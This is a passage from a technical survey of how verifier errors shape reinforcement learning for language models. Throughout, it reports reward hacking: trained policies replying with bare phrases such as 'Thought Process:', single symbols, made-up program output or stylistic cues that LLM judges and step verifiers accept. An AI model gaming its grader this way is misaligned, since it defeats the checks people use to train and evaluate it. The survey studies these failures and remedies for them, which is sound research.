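| Accepts all correct answers and 70% of wrong ones | 30.0 | 36.3 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Accepts all correct answers and 47% of wrong ones | 30.0 | 41.1 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| Accepts half of correct answers and no wrong ones | 30.0 | 40.5 | 57.0 | 77.6 | 99.5 | 100 |

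With the first two verifiers, drawing more than eight samples brings almost no further gain. False negatives lower the limit when there are also false positives. A verifier that accepts half of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones has a limit of 31%, barely better than choosing at random.

The formula assumes that samples are independent and that p and α are the same for every problem, but real problem sets vary. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is still 30%, but with α = 0.47 the limit falls from 48% to 38%, because sampling cannot help where p is zero. Uneven false positives have the opposite effect. If the verifier accepts every wrong answer on 47% of the problems and none on the rest, the limit rises from 48% to 67%. The formula also assumes a random choice among the accepted answers, and a majority vote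 can beat the limit if the wrong answers differ from one another.

When a verifier returns a score, Best-of-N keeps only the top-scoring candidate, so no single α describes the verifier. As N grows, the outcome depends increasingly on the few solutions with the highest scores. Suppose that 1% of correct solutions and 0.1% of wrong ones score above 0.99. With p = 0.3, 81% of the solutions scoring above 0.99 are correct. If 1% of wrong solutions also score that high, only 30% are correct, however well the verifier distinguishes correct from wrong solutions at lower scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical study that reaches the same conclusion and adds that tests with few samples cannot predict the limit. The same effect could explain the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates.

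### From selection to training

In the example with α = 0.70, the verifier accepts 79% of the samples, made up of 30% that are correct and 49% that are wrong. Selection does not change these proportions. Reinforcement learning aims to raise the total, and the reward does not favor correct samples over wrong ones that the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the training objective for a verifier that accepts every correct answer, which is the probability of acceptance averaged over problems. A policy that solves every problem reaches the maximum of 1, but so does a policy that always writes a wrong answer the verifier accepts.

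Most of the training runs below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to the same problem, the verifier gives each one a reward r_i, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of eight responses is empty and receives a reward of 1, while the other seven are failed attempts that receive 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the empty response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt gets −0.38. If five of the seven attempts had been correct, the empty response would get only +0.58, the same as each correct answer. Training therefore reinforces a false positive most strongly on problems the policy cannot yet solve. If all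 eight responses receive the reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

Rare replies turn up often enough to matter. In each batch, Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, so a reply that the policy produces once in a thousand attempts would appear about eight times.

Random mistakes do much less harm in training than in selection. In the example above, a verifier that accepts 47% of wrong answers by chance limits Best-of-N accuracy to 48%. Training with the same verifier still pushes the policy toward correct answers, because the verifier always rewards them and rewards wrong answers only 47% of the time. Gupta and Joshi measure the strength of this signal as J = 1 − FPR − FNR, which is 0.53 here. In theory, learning slows as J approaches zero, and the policy gets worse if J is negative.

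Experiments partly support the theory. In one study from their survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4. The theory also covers only errors that don't depend on what the policy writes. If the verifier responds to a superficial cue, the policy can learn to produce that cue, which raises the false positive rate during training.

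### Policies that stopped answering

The run that led Zhao and colleagues to their "master keys" is an extreme case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions using REINFORCE with normalised rewards, and Qwen2.5-72B was the judge. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's replies contained only "Thought Process:". Another 3.00% were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were variants of that sentence. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

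At that acceptance rate, the empty reply has the higher expected reward on any question where the judge accepts real attempts less than 90% of the time. Language models often open real solutions with such a phrase, so the policy probably only had to learn to stop after the first line. Training included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but this did not prevent the collapse.

Whether a model collapses when trained against a judge depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of ten training runs against a yes/no judge on MATH that differed only in random seed. Five collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that became permanent within about 170 steps. One run without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

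Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and rewarded a response if either a rule-based checker or a learned verifier accepted it. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o grade the responses to 1,000 training problems as an estimate of the true reward. With R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a generative verifier they had fine-tuned, the training reward jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's estimate fell. Qwen2.5-7B had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long runs of gibberish.

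The same thing happened after about 400 steps of training on Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematics problems, and after about 200 steps on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science problems. The table gives the best checkpoint's results from each run, on the science test GPQA-Diamond for policies trained on science and on six mathematics benchmarks for the others.

| Training problems | Before training (%) | Rules only (%) | Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (%) | Rules and General-Verifier (%) |
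|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

Best-checkpoint scores leave out any later collapse, but even by this measure, the policy trained against the exploited verifier was slightly worse on the science problems than before training. General-Verifier is also a fine-tuned generative model, and it readily accepts some empty replies in static tests, yet adding it to the rules improved the result every time. So this kind of verifier can be useful as a reward even if it has weaknesses that a policy might learn to exploit.

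When Huang and colleagues used the discriminative verifier xVerify-3B instead, the gap between its reward and GPT-4o's never exceeded 0.004. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose to 21.7% by step 550 and did not collapse later. They therefore recommend discriminative verifiers for training, but, as in the static tests, the two verifiers differ in more than the form of their output, since xVerify-3B also has twice as many parameters. The generative model that R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B came from was not exploited during training either, although it accepted nearly as many single symbols as R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B in the static test. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find its flaws.

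Gaia2, Meta's test environment for agents that use software tools, provides an example outside mathematics. During training, an agent won a language-model judge's approval by putting complex strings of code into its actions. A filter for short or empty replies would not have caught this, because the agent was adding text that the judge handled badly.

### Step verifiers as the only reward

Tiwari and colleagues used a step verifier's score as the whole reward, whereas the runs described so far all had a reference answer to compare with. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, once against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and once against the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork verifier.

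The reward from Qwen's verifier reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy responded to every problem with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error. Qwen's verifier checks for faulty steps, and the reward was the lowest step score, so a solution that makes no claims loses no points. If each step of a real attempt has a 10% chance of containing an error that the verifier detects, a ten-step attempt has a 65% chance of containing at least one. The failure comes as much from rewarding the absence of visible errors as from the verifier's judgment of that sentence.

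When trained against the Skywork verifier, the policy kept writing full solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. To find out what had earned the extra reward, the researchers had the trained policy write solutions to 2025 AIME problems and then reworded them.

| Solutions scored by the Skywork verifier | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
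| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, and the paper attributes this share to style. The share could be too high, because rewording may have changed some of the content, for instance by dropping an unusual step or garbling a formula. The paper also doesn't report how rewording affects the untrained policy's solutions. The share could instead be too low, because a reworded solution keeps its order, its number of steps and roughly its length, so it still earns any reward for those features. The remaining 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy hardly changed.

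The choice of policy and problems also limits what these runs can show. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rarely solves an AIME problem, and the 2024 competition had only 30, so an accuracy of 3–4% means about one solved problem. With almost no correct solutions to reinforce, even a fairly good verifier could do little more than distinguish between kinds of failure. For a stronger policy, solving the problem might have been the easiest way to a high score.

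The experiments in *VeriGate* address part of this objection with easier problems and two sizes of policy. They compare two separately trained policies at each size, one trained on a rule-based answer checker and the other on the product of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's step scores. At 1.5 billion parameters, the first solved 71.11% of GSM8K problems and the second 31.16%. At 7 billion parameters, they were nearly equal, at 92.33% and 92.00%. The larger policy may have been good enough to earn high step scores with correct reasoning. But the larger runs, unlike the smaller ones, updated only a small set of added weights, which makes it harder for a policy to move far from where it started.

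The damage also depended on the verifier. The policy solved 36.2% of MATH-500 when trained with step scores from the older Math-Shepherd verifier, against 14.2% with Qwen's verifier and 39.8% with the rule-based checker. Math-Shepherd is generally worse than Qwen's verifier at finding errors, so benchmark accuracy did not predict which was safer to train against.

In the same paper, wrong solutions that Qwen's verifier scored highly tended to have more words and steps than wrong solutions with low scores, and certain stylistic words recurred in them. On a set of hard problems, solutions from the policy trained on Qwen's step scores averaged 0.51 from Qwen's verifier but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's. When nobody knows the right answers, a large gap between scores from the training verifier and from one not used in training is a useful warning sign, although two verifiers with the same weakness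 would not show this gap.

### When a policy finds the cue

These runs do not show why a policy exploits one weakness and ignores another. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this by building verifiers with known flaws. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always compute the true reward. Two policies, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a flawless verifier. The researchers then changed the verifier so that it also accepted any response containing a chosen word.

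Gupta and Joshi report that when the word was "python", final accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. In both runs, the policy learned a way of answering along with the word. Responses that began with "Certainly!" went on to mostly correct arithmetic. In the "python" run, the policy wrote a short Python program and then made up its output, which was usually wrong.

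Under GRPO, learning stops in both runs once every response contains the word, because every response then earns the same reward and all the advantages are zero. The policy's arithmetic stays as it was at that point. In the "Certainly" run, the responses still included sound working, but in the "python" run, the word had replaced it.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by conditional advantage, the average advantage of all responses that contain the cue, computed from the true reward instead of the flawed one. It is positive if responses with the cue are right more often than the others. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token sequences as the cue and compared the outcomes.

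| How often the policy used the cue at first | Responses with the cue are right more often | Responses with the cue are right less often |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy collapses |
| Rarely | The cue spreads, and accuracy levels off | The cue fades and does little harm |

A policy can learn to exploit a cue only if it already produces the cue sometimes and the cue raises its reward from the flawed verifier, which is the only reward it receives. Conditional advantage instead measures whether the cue is associated with correct answers. Rare cues spread more easily when they have this association. For common cues, the association determines how much skill the policy loses.

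A policy may not learn to exploit a cue that fools the verifier only some of the time. In a third case that Gupta and Joshi describe, the false positive fired only half the time and the policy did not exploit it, which they attribute to a low conditional advantage. Comparing expected rewards explains this only in part. A trick that works half the time has a lower expected reward than an honest attempt once the policy solves more than half of the problems, but these policies started at about 20%, when the trick would still have had the higher expected reward.

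The collapse in Zhao and colleagues' run fits the first condition better than the full pattern. An empty reply is never right, so its conditional advantage is as low as possible, and if the policy rarely wrote one at first, it should have faded according to the table. Either the untrained model produced bare opening phrases more often than one would expect, or a judge that accepts them on 90% of questions rewards them enough to make up for their initial rarity. Zhao and colleagues do not report how common these replies were before training, which is needed to decide between the two explanations.

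Another of Egashira and colleagues' tests shows that a verifier's initial error rate can be a poor guide to the results of training against it. They had the verifier accept answers close to the true one. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, if the right answer was 79.637, any answer from 71.7 to 87.6 passed. Accuracy levelled off, because approximate arithmetic is still partly right. They then cut the accepted range in half, so that wrong answers passed only if they erred in one direction. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the policy learned to overshoot or undershoot systematically.

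*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) varied a different property, how many problems share the same wrongly accepted answer. Its verifier accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, so the false positive rate stayed fixed whether or not problems shared that answer. Sharing could either suppress or amplify exploitation of the verifier. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to policies whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points, so a team that fixes a verifier by counting its remaining errors could easily fix the wrong ones. Empty replies are an extreme case of sharing, since the same string can fool a verifier on nearly any question.

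False negatives were much less harmful in these experiments, as they are in Best-of-N. In the most extreme test, Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. OLMo3-7B learned to repeat English words until the language detector no longer classified the text as English. False negatives that the policy cannot avoid are more serious, because a policy gets no signal in a subject where the verifier rejects every answer.

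*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about verifiers that accept too much, using a task whose rules exist as executable code. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately degraded verifiers and scored every response with an exact one. Training against one over-accepting verifier led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every replication, and a second over-accepting verifier with a different flaw lowered it more. This study and Egashira and colleagues' used small policies and artificial flaws. The two studies show what can happen and why, but real verifiers have many weaknesses at once, and these may interact.

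### Consulting the step verifier only when every sample fails

The remedy in *VeriGate* is to restrict when training uses the step verifier's scores, without changing the verifier. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and a rule-based checker grades the final answers. If some are right and some are wrong, training uses only those grades. If all eight are right, there is nothing to learn. If all eight are wrong, the grades would give every solution a GRPO advantage of zero, so training uses the step scores instead.

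In that case, each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so an early step gets credit for the reasoning it leads to. The method then subtracts the average of these sums over all eight solutions and divides by their standard deviation. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as the step verifier.

| Reward during training | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AMC (%) |
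|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Product of step scores, only when all eight fail | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate's sums, on every problem | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| VeriGate's sums, only when all eight fail | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Restricting the step verifier to failed groups undid nearly all of the damage, even with the crude product. Without the restriction, VeriGate's sums helped a good deal but did not match the rule-based checker. The paper's headline improvement of about 20% over the checker is an average of the relative gains on six benchmarks, and most of it comes from two of them. Average accuracy rose by 3 points, from 24.8% to 27.8%. At 7 billion parameters, the gain was zero on GSM8K and 0.7 points on MATH-500.

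The step verifier still has substantial influence, because before training the smaller policy failed all its attempts on 45.6% of MATH problems and on 82.9% of problems in a harder set. The paper also finds that step scores track correctness much less closely on harder sets than on MATH-500.

*VeriGate* proves that adding the same constant to all of the summed scores for a problem, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. A stylistic habit that inflates every solution equally is therefore not rewarded, but a cue that appears in only some of the eight solutions still is. The proof applies to the sums, not to the step scores behind them. If a habit adds 0.1 to the score of every step, the first step of a twelve-step solution gains 1.2 and the first step of a six-step solution gains 0.6. This favors longer solutions and brings back the preference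 for extra steps that averaging and summing tend to create.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the smaller policy only on MATH problems that it had failed in every attempt, where the rule-based checker gives no reward. With the checker alone, the policy then solved 49.4% of GSM8K, compared with 64.5% using the product of step scores and 68.0% using VeriGate. The product of step scores ruins training on ordinary problems, but it can be better than no reward. However, the paper does not give the untrained policy's accuracy. The checker-only policy may have lost skills through aimless updates, in which case the step scores helped more by preventing that loss than by improving the policy.

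This remedy needs a reliable checker of final answers, so it doesn't help with proofs or open-ended questions. Egashira and colleagues tested a method that needs fewer reliable grades, replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to rescue the runs that had levelled off, but the "python" run still collapsed at that rate and needed it on every second step. In most cases the policy learned to combine the cue with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. Later policies could therefore still exploit the flawed verifier unless it was retrained.

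## Repairing verifiers by changing their training data

The most direct way to stop a verifier from relying on a superficial cue is to remove the correlation between the cue and correctness in the training data. Developers can do this through data augmentation, either by adding examples that contain the cue but are labeled "wrong" or by rewording existing examples and keeping their labels.

In the earlier example, the word "therefore" appeared in 90% of the 73 valid training steps and 30% of the 27 invalid ones. To make the word equally common in both groups by adding invalid steps that contain it, a developer would need to add 162 steps. Only 28% of the steps would then be valid, and a verifier that could not tell valid steps from invalid ones would be right most often if it rejected every step.

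Editing takes fewer examples. The developer can copy all 100 steps, delete "therefore" from the copies that have it and insert it into the rest. Among the 200 originals and copies, half of the valid steps and half of the invalid steps then contain the word, and 73% of all steps are still valid. This works only if the developer already suspects the word and no edit changes whether a step is valid.

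### First sentences labelled as wrong

Zhao and colleagues took the first approach when they trained Master-RM, a pair of answer checkers meant to reject empty replies. They started with 160,000 examples that another group had released. Each contains a question, a reference answer, a response from a small Qwen model and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They then picked 20,000 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO.

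One question asks for the yearly premium on property insured for 120,000 yuan at a rate of 5%. The correct answer is 6,000 yuan. GPT-4o-mini's first sentence restates the task and gives a first step, to "start by identifying the insured amount". It sounds like the beginning of a good solution but doesn't contain an answer.

The researchers checked that none of the new sentences matched the ten replies in their test. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples. The table compares the results with the untuned Qwen2.5-7B and with Multi-sub RM, which the other group had trained from the same base model without the added data.

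| Average FPR over the ten replies | Qwen2.5-7B, untuned (%) | Multi-sub RM, 7B (%) | Master-RM, 7B (%) | Master-RM, 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MATH | 22.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All five sets | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Ordinary verifier training accounts for 11.5 of the 12.5 percentage points between the untuned model and the smaller Master-RM, and the 20,000 added sentences account for the remaining point. Nearly all of the benefit from the added sentences came on NaturalReasoning, the set of open-ended questions. There, acceptance of "Let's solve this problem step by step." fell from 8.8% to 0.0%. Although the added examples were sentences, acceptance of a lone colon also fell, from 11.0% to 2.9%, and that of a blank space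 fell from 11.5% to 0.1%. The larger Master-RM was trained on the same added sentences but still accepted the Spanish word for "solution" on 5.4% of these questions.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the added examples, because the untuned model ran with a different prompt and Multi-sub RM may have been trained with different settings. Retraining on the original 160,000 examples with Zhao and colleagues' settings would isolate it. Ordinary verifier training does not reliably solve the problem either, since Huang and colleagues' R1-Distill-Verifier accepted more worthless answers after it than before.

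The additions reduced accuracy on ordinary responses only slightly. The smaller Master-RM scored 94.5% on VerifyBench, against 95.0% for Multi-sub RM and 89.1% for the untuned model. On the harder version of that benchmark, it scored 84.4%, above Multi-sub RM's 82.5% and the untuned model's 80.2%. Its kappa for agreement with human graders was 0.90, almost the same as Multi-sub RM's 0.91.

A collapsed training run prompted this work, but Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed replies, not by training a policy against it. Such a policy might find a different weakness. Zhao and colleagues also say that they did not test one group of cues, phrases late in a solution that suggest reflection, self-checking or backtracking.

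### Examples built from a checker's own mistakes

While Master-RM's additions target one known weakness, *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the mistakes that answer checkers make and built training examples around them. The researchers collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. Three Qwen2.5 models judged each response, and the researchers discarded the cases on which all three agreed, because these would teach a new checker little. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several different prompts. Cases with consistent verdicts became training data. Human annotators settled the others, which mostly went into a test set called VerifierBench.

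The researchers enlarged the training data in three ways. For the first, experts reviewed 5,000 labelled cases and wrote down why the judges had failed. Clustering these notes gave more than 20 types of error, and a template for each type guided the writing of new examples. One type occurs when a question asks for a simplified expression. If the reference is x + 1 and the response is (x² − 1)/(x − 1), a checker that tests only for equivalence will accept the response even though it is not simplified. Another type is leniency towards conceptual errors in fluent responses.

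The second method changes the form of an answer without changing whether it is correct. DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three equivalent versions of each reference answer, for example by rearranging a formula or turning a fraction into a decimal. A symbolic algebra program checked that the versions were equal, and experts reviewed a sample. These examples teach a verifier not to reject a right answer because of its notation.

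The third method varies the text around the answer. The researchers used language models to rewrite the checker's instructions in many ways, and they removed the first 20%, 40% or 60% of some long chains of reasoning.

Liu and colleagues measured the first two methods separately with a 7-billion-parameter checker.

| Training data | Accuracy on VerifierBench (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered responses only | 84.0 | 79.8 |
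| With error-driven examples | 86.4 | 82.0 |
| With equivalent formulas | 86.7 | 82.8 |
| With both | 87.5 | 83.4 |

The paper describes the two methods as synergistic, but together they add 3.5 points, less than the 5.1-point sum of their separate gains. They seem to correct some of the same mistakes. Most of the improvement again came from ordinary verifier training, since untuned Qwen2.5-7B scores 57.9% on this test. But that score understates the untuned model's ability, because the researchers had removed every case on which it agreed with two larger models from its family. The error-driven examples also cover many kinds of mistake, so the 2.4-point gain does not specifically measure resistance to superficial cues.

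Liu and colleagues tested whether checkers still work when their own instructions are reworded. They ran several checkers on the hard part of VerifyBench, first with a familiar prompt and then with the benchmark's prompt, which was new to them. All three sizes of CompassVerifier stayed above 86% accuracy, although F1 fell by 2.4 points for the smallest and 6.8 points for the largest. The xVerify models and Multi-sub RM stopped following the instructions and received no score.

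The checkers that had best resisted worthless replies in earlier tests were trained on one fixed prompt, which apparently taught them to reject bad replies only when the prompt resembled that one. Master-RM uses the same prompt as Multi-sub RM and may share this weakness.

CompassVerifier also has a third verdict, "invalid", for responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. Even strong general models were much worse at recognising these than at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers argue that invalid responses deserve separate treatment because they are especially open to exploitation in reinforcement learning. In their GRPO runs, policies trained with CompassVerifier scored higher on competition mathematics than those trained with a rule-based checker or other models. These scores show that it is a useful reward, but they do not measure how well it judges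 a policy that has already learned to exploit a superficial cue.

### True steps in the wrong place

Step verifiers need training examples other than truncated solutions. A truncated solution is obviously incomplete, but the errors that mislead a step verifier occur inside complete, well-written solutions. Wrong examples that look right are called hard negatives, and PRISM, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, takes them from the solutions themselves.

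The researchers first used PRM800K's human labels to pair correct steps with incorrect ones that continue the same partial solution, which gave about 26,000 pairs. They then took later steps of a solution and presented each as a wrong continuation of an earlier point. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new labelling.

In Tim's cable problem, suppose the latest step in the solution is that Netflix costs 10 dollars. The correct next step is that Hulu and Disney Plus cost 16 dollars together. The hard negative is the solution's last line, that Tim saves 34 dollars. That line is true, fluent and in the same style as the correct step, but the steps so far don't yet support it. To tell the two apart, a verifier has to consider what the earlier steps have established.

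PRISM's loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ is the score of the correct step, r⁻ is the score of the wrong one and σ is the sigmoid function. With scores of 0.85 and 0.80 the loss is 0.67, and with the scores reversed it is 0.72. A stock phrase that adds the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged.

Training begins with pairs in which the correct step already scores far higher than the wrong one, then moves on to pairs with closer scores. The final set of 132,000 pairs excludes those in which the wrong step scores higher, because they tend to make training unstable. The drawback is that this removes exactly the pairs the verifier gets wrong.

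The table shows *PRMBench* results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and versions of it with further training. The last column gives J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

| Further training | FPR (%) | FNR (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 4.3 | 0.26 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 human-labelled pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 | 0.32 |
| The same, from easy to hard | 60.6 | 7.2 | 0.32 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 | 0.27 |
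| PRISM (pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, easy to hard) | 47.1 | 12.7 | 0.40 |

The extra examples had almost no effect with cross-entropy but a large effect with the pairwise loss. One likely reason is that a later step is often correct in itself, so under cross-entropy the same sentence is labeled "correct" in one place and "wrong" in another. The pairwise loss depends only on which step fits better at a given point.

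PRISM also made the verifier stricter, and it now rejects 12.7% of correct steps, three times as many as before. But J rose from 0.26 to 0.40, so the verifier also got better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones, rather than only applying a stricter cutoff.

The verifier improved most on errors like those in its new examples. On *PRMBench*, its score for circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0 by the end of training. Its score for plain false statements rose only from 71.7 to 73.8, and its score for errors stated with unwarranted confidence fell from 78.5 to 75.6. The new examples had conclusions that appeared before their support, which resemble circular reasoning more than false statements.

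PRISM's results are less favourable on ProcessBench, where the mistakes are ones that models made on their own, not inserted ones. There, PRISM mostly missed fewer errors but rejected more sound solutions. On the MATH problems, its last reported stage raised the share of errors found from 67.0% to 72.6% but cut the share of sound solutions accepted from 91.1% to 82.0%, and F1 barely changed. On OlympiadBench, error detection rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, acceptance of sound solutions fell from 85.5% to 72.6%, and F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8.

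### PRISM in selection and training

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was trained on solutions by Qwen models, so Agrawal and colleagues also tested selection among solutions by another model, Llama-3.2-3B. PRISM beat the original verifier with both models' solutions, and by more with Llama's, both in Best-of-N and in a search that used the scores to choose each next step. One would expect this pattern if the repair weakened cues specific to Qwen's writing. However, the tests used only 100 problems from MATH-500, so a five-point lead would mean five problems. Both methods used the scores to weight a majority vote instead of picking a single winner, so one badly overrated solution has less effect on the result.

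The increase in false negatives reduces the benefit. In the earlier Best-of-N example, lowering the FPR from 70% to 47% raised the limit on accuracy from 38% to 48%. With the false negative rates from the table included, the limit rises only from 37% to 44%.

PRISM was at best a partial repair when used as a training reward. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO, using either the original step verifier or PRISM as the reward. PRISM raised accuracy from 31.16% to 42.53% on GSM8K but only from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500, and accuracy fell slightly on two of the other benchmarks.

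The scores for the original verifier match those in *VeriGate* on all six benchmarks, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same run. In *VeriGate*, a policy of the same size reached 71.11% on GSM8K when a rule-based answer checker supplied the reward. PRISM closed 28% of the gap between the original verifier and the answer checker on GSM8K, and 6% on MATH-500. Using the unrepaired verifier only when every sample failed had closed almost all of the gap.

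### Changing the words and keeping the verdict

The methods so far mainly add wrong examples. Paraphrases offer a way to reduce a verifier's sensitivity to wording without teaching it to reject more. *reWordBench* (2025) applies this idea to general reward models. For each response y with a target score s, a program generates a paraphrase ỹ, and training minimises

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))².

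The first term pulls the score towards its target, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of the two versions. If a good response with a target of 1 scores 0.9 and its paraphrase scores 0.6, the terms with α = 1 are 0.01 and 0.09, so most of the loss comes from the difference between the two scores. The first term is still needed because a model could minimise the second by giving every text the same score.

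The researchers used only paraphrases because nobody can list every way a text might vary, but the models also became more robust to other changes. This suggests that the approach may help with cues a developer has not thought of, although the models judged general responses, not mathematical reasoning.

For step verifiers, which solutions are paraphrased may matter more than how. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording ordinary solutions hardly changed their scores, so those solutions leave little to correct. But rewording solutions from a policy trained against a verifier removed 43% of the policy's gain in reward. Training a verifier on paraphrases of such solutions would target the wording it overrates.

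*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds two kinds of pairs to the training data, again for general reward models. In the first kind, a language model rewrites an answer to change a quality that ought to matter, and the better version gets the higher label. The rewrite can also change the style by accident, so a model trained only on these pairs might still learn to judge answers by style. The second kind guards against this by pairing two answers with a question that neither is relevant to and labelling them a tie.

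Suppose two solutions to Tim's problem, one in bullet points and one in plain sentences, appear under a question about the length of a rope. Neither deserves credit, so using bullet points should not raise a solution's score. A verifier that returns yes or no could learn from the same pairs if both solutions were labeled "wrong". This would also train it to compare a solution with its question. The tests with swapped questions suggest that some step verifiers do this poorly.

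Counterfactual examples for step verifiers must also keep the later steps consistent with the inserted error. Suppose an editor changes the price of the pair in Tim's problem from 16 dollars to 8 but leaves the final saving at 34 dollars. A verifier can then detect the error by noticing that the solution contradicts itself, without checking the price. If the editor also changes the saving to 42 dollars, everything after the mistake follows from it, and the verifier can detect the error only by checking the price.

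*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* automates this second kind of edit. It starts from a chain of formal logic that a program has verified, inserts an error at a chosen step and recomputes all the later steps. A program then confirms that the faulty step does not follow from the steps before it, so the position of the first error is certain. Finally, the method translates the original and altered chains into English. Verifiers trained on these pairs were better at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems, but the evidence that the benefit carries over to mathematics is preliminary. The method can only produce errors that its formal templates can express, which may exclude everyday misreadings such as the one in Tim's problem.

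### Searching for new weaknesses during training

A fixed set of added examples cannot adapt once the verifier has learned to handle them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) replaces the fixed set with a second model, the generator, that keeps writing new errors. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B. The generator rewrites a step from a correct MATH solution. Its reward is +1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The verifier's reward is +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

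The generator and verifier take turns training, each receiving five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the verifier's examples are original correct steps, and the other half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator. The earlier errors are included so that the verifier does not forget how to catch them. Nobody has to identify misleading cues in advance, because training rewards the generator for using any feature that helps an error get past the verifier, whether confident wording or a tidy layout.

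The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier step verifier, and of 5.3 points on unfamiliar problems. The verifier helped OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solve 91.4% of MATH500 and 89.4% of OlympiadBench. A baseline labelled "Hard Neg.", presumably a verifier trained on a fixed set of hard negatives, reached 91.2% and 79.2%. Training on a changing set of errors thus made little difference on the kind of problem used in training, but a large one on harder problems.

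The weak point is the labeling. A program labels each rewritten step as correct or wrong by comparing it with the reference solution. It checks how similar the text is, whether the nouns and numbers match, and whether the operations come in the same order. A correct step that uses a different method can therefore be labeled wrong.

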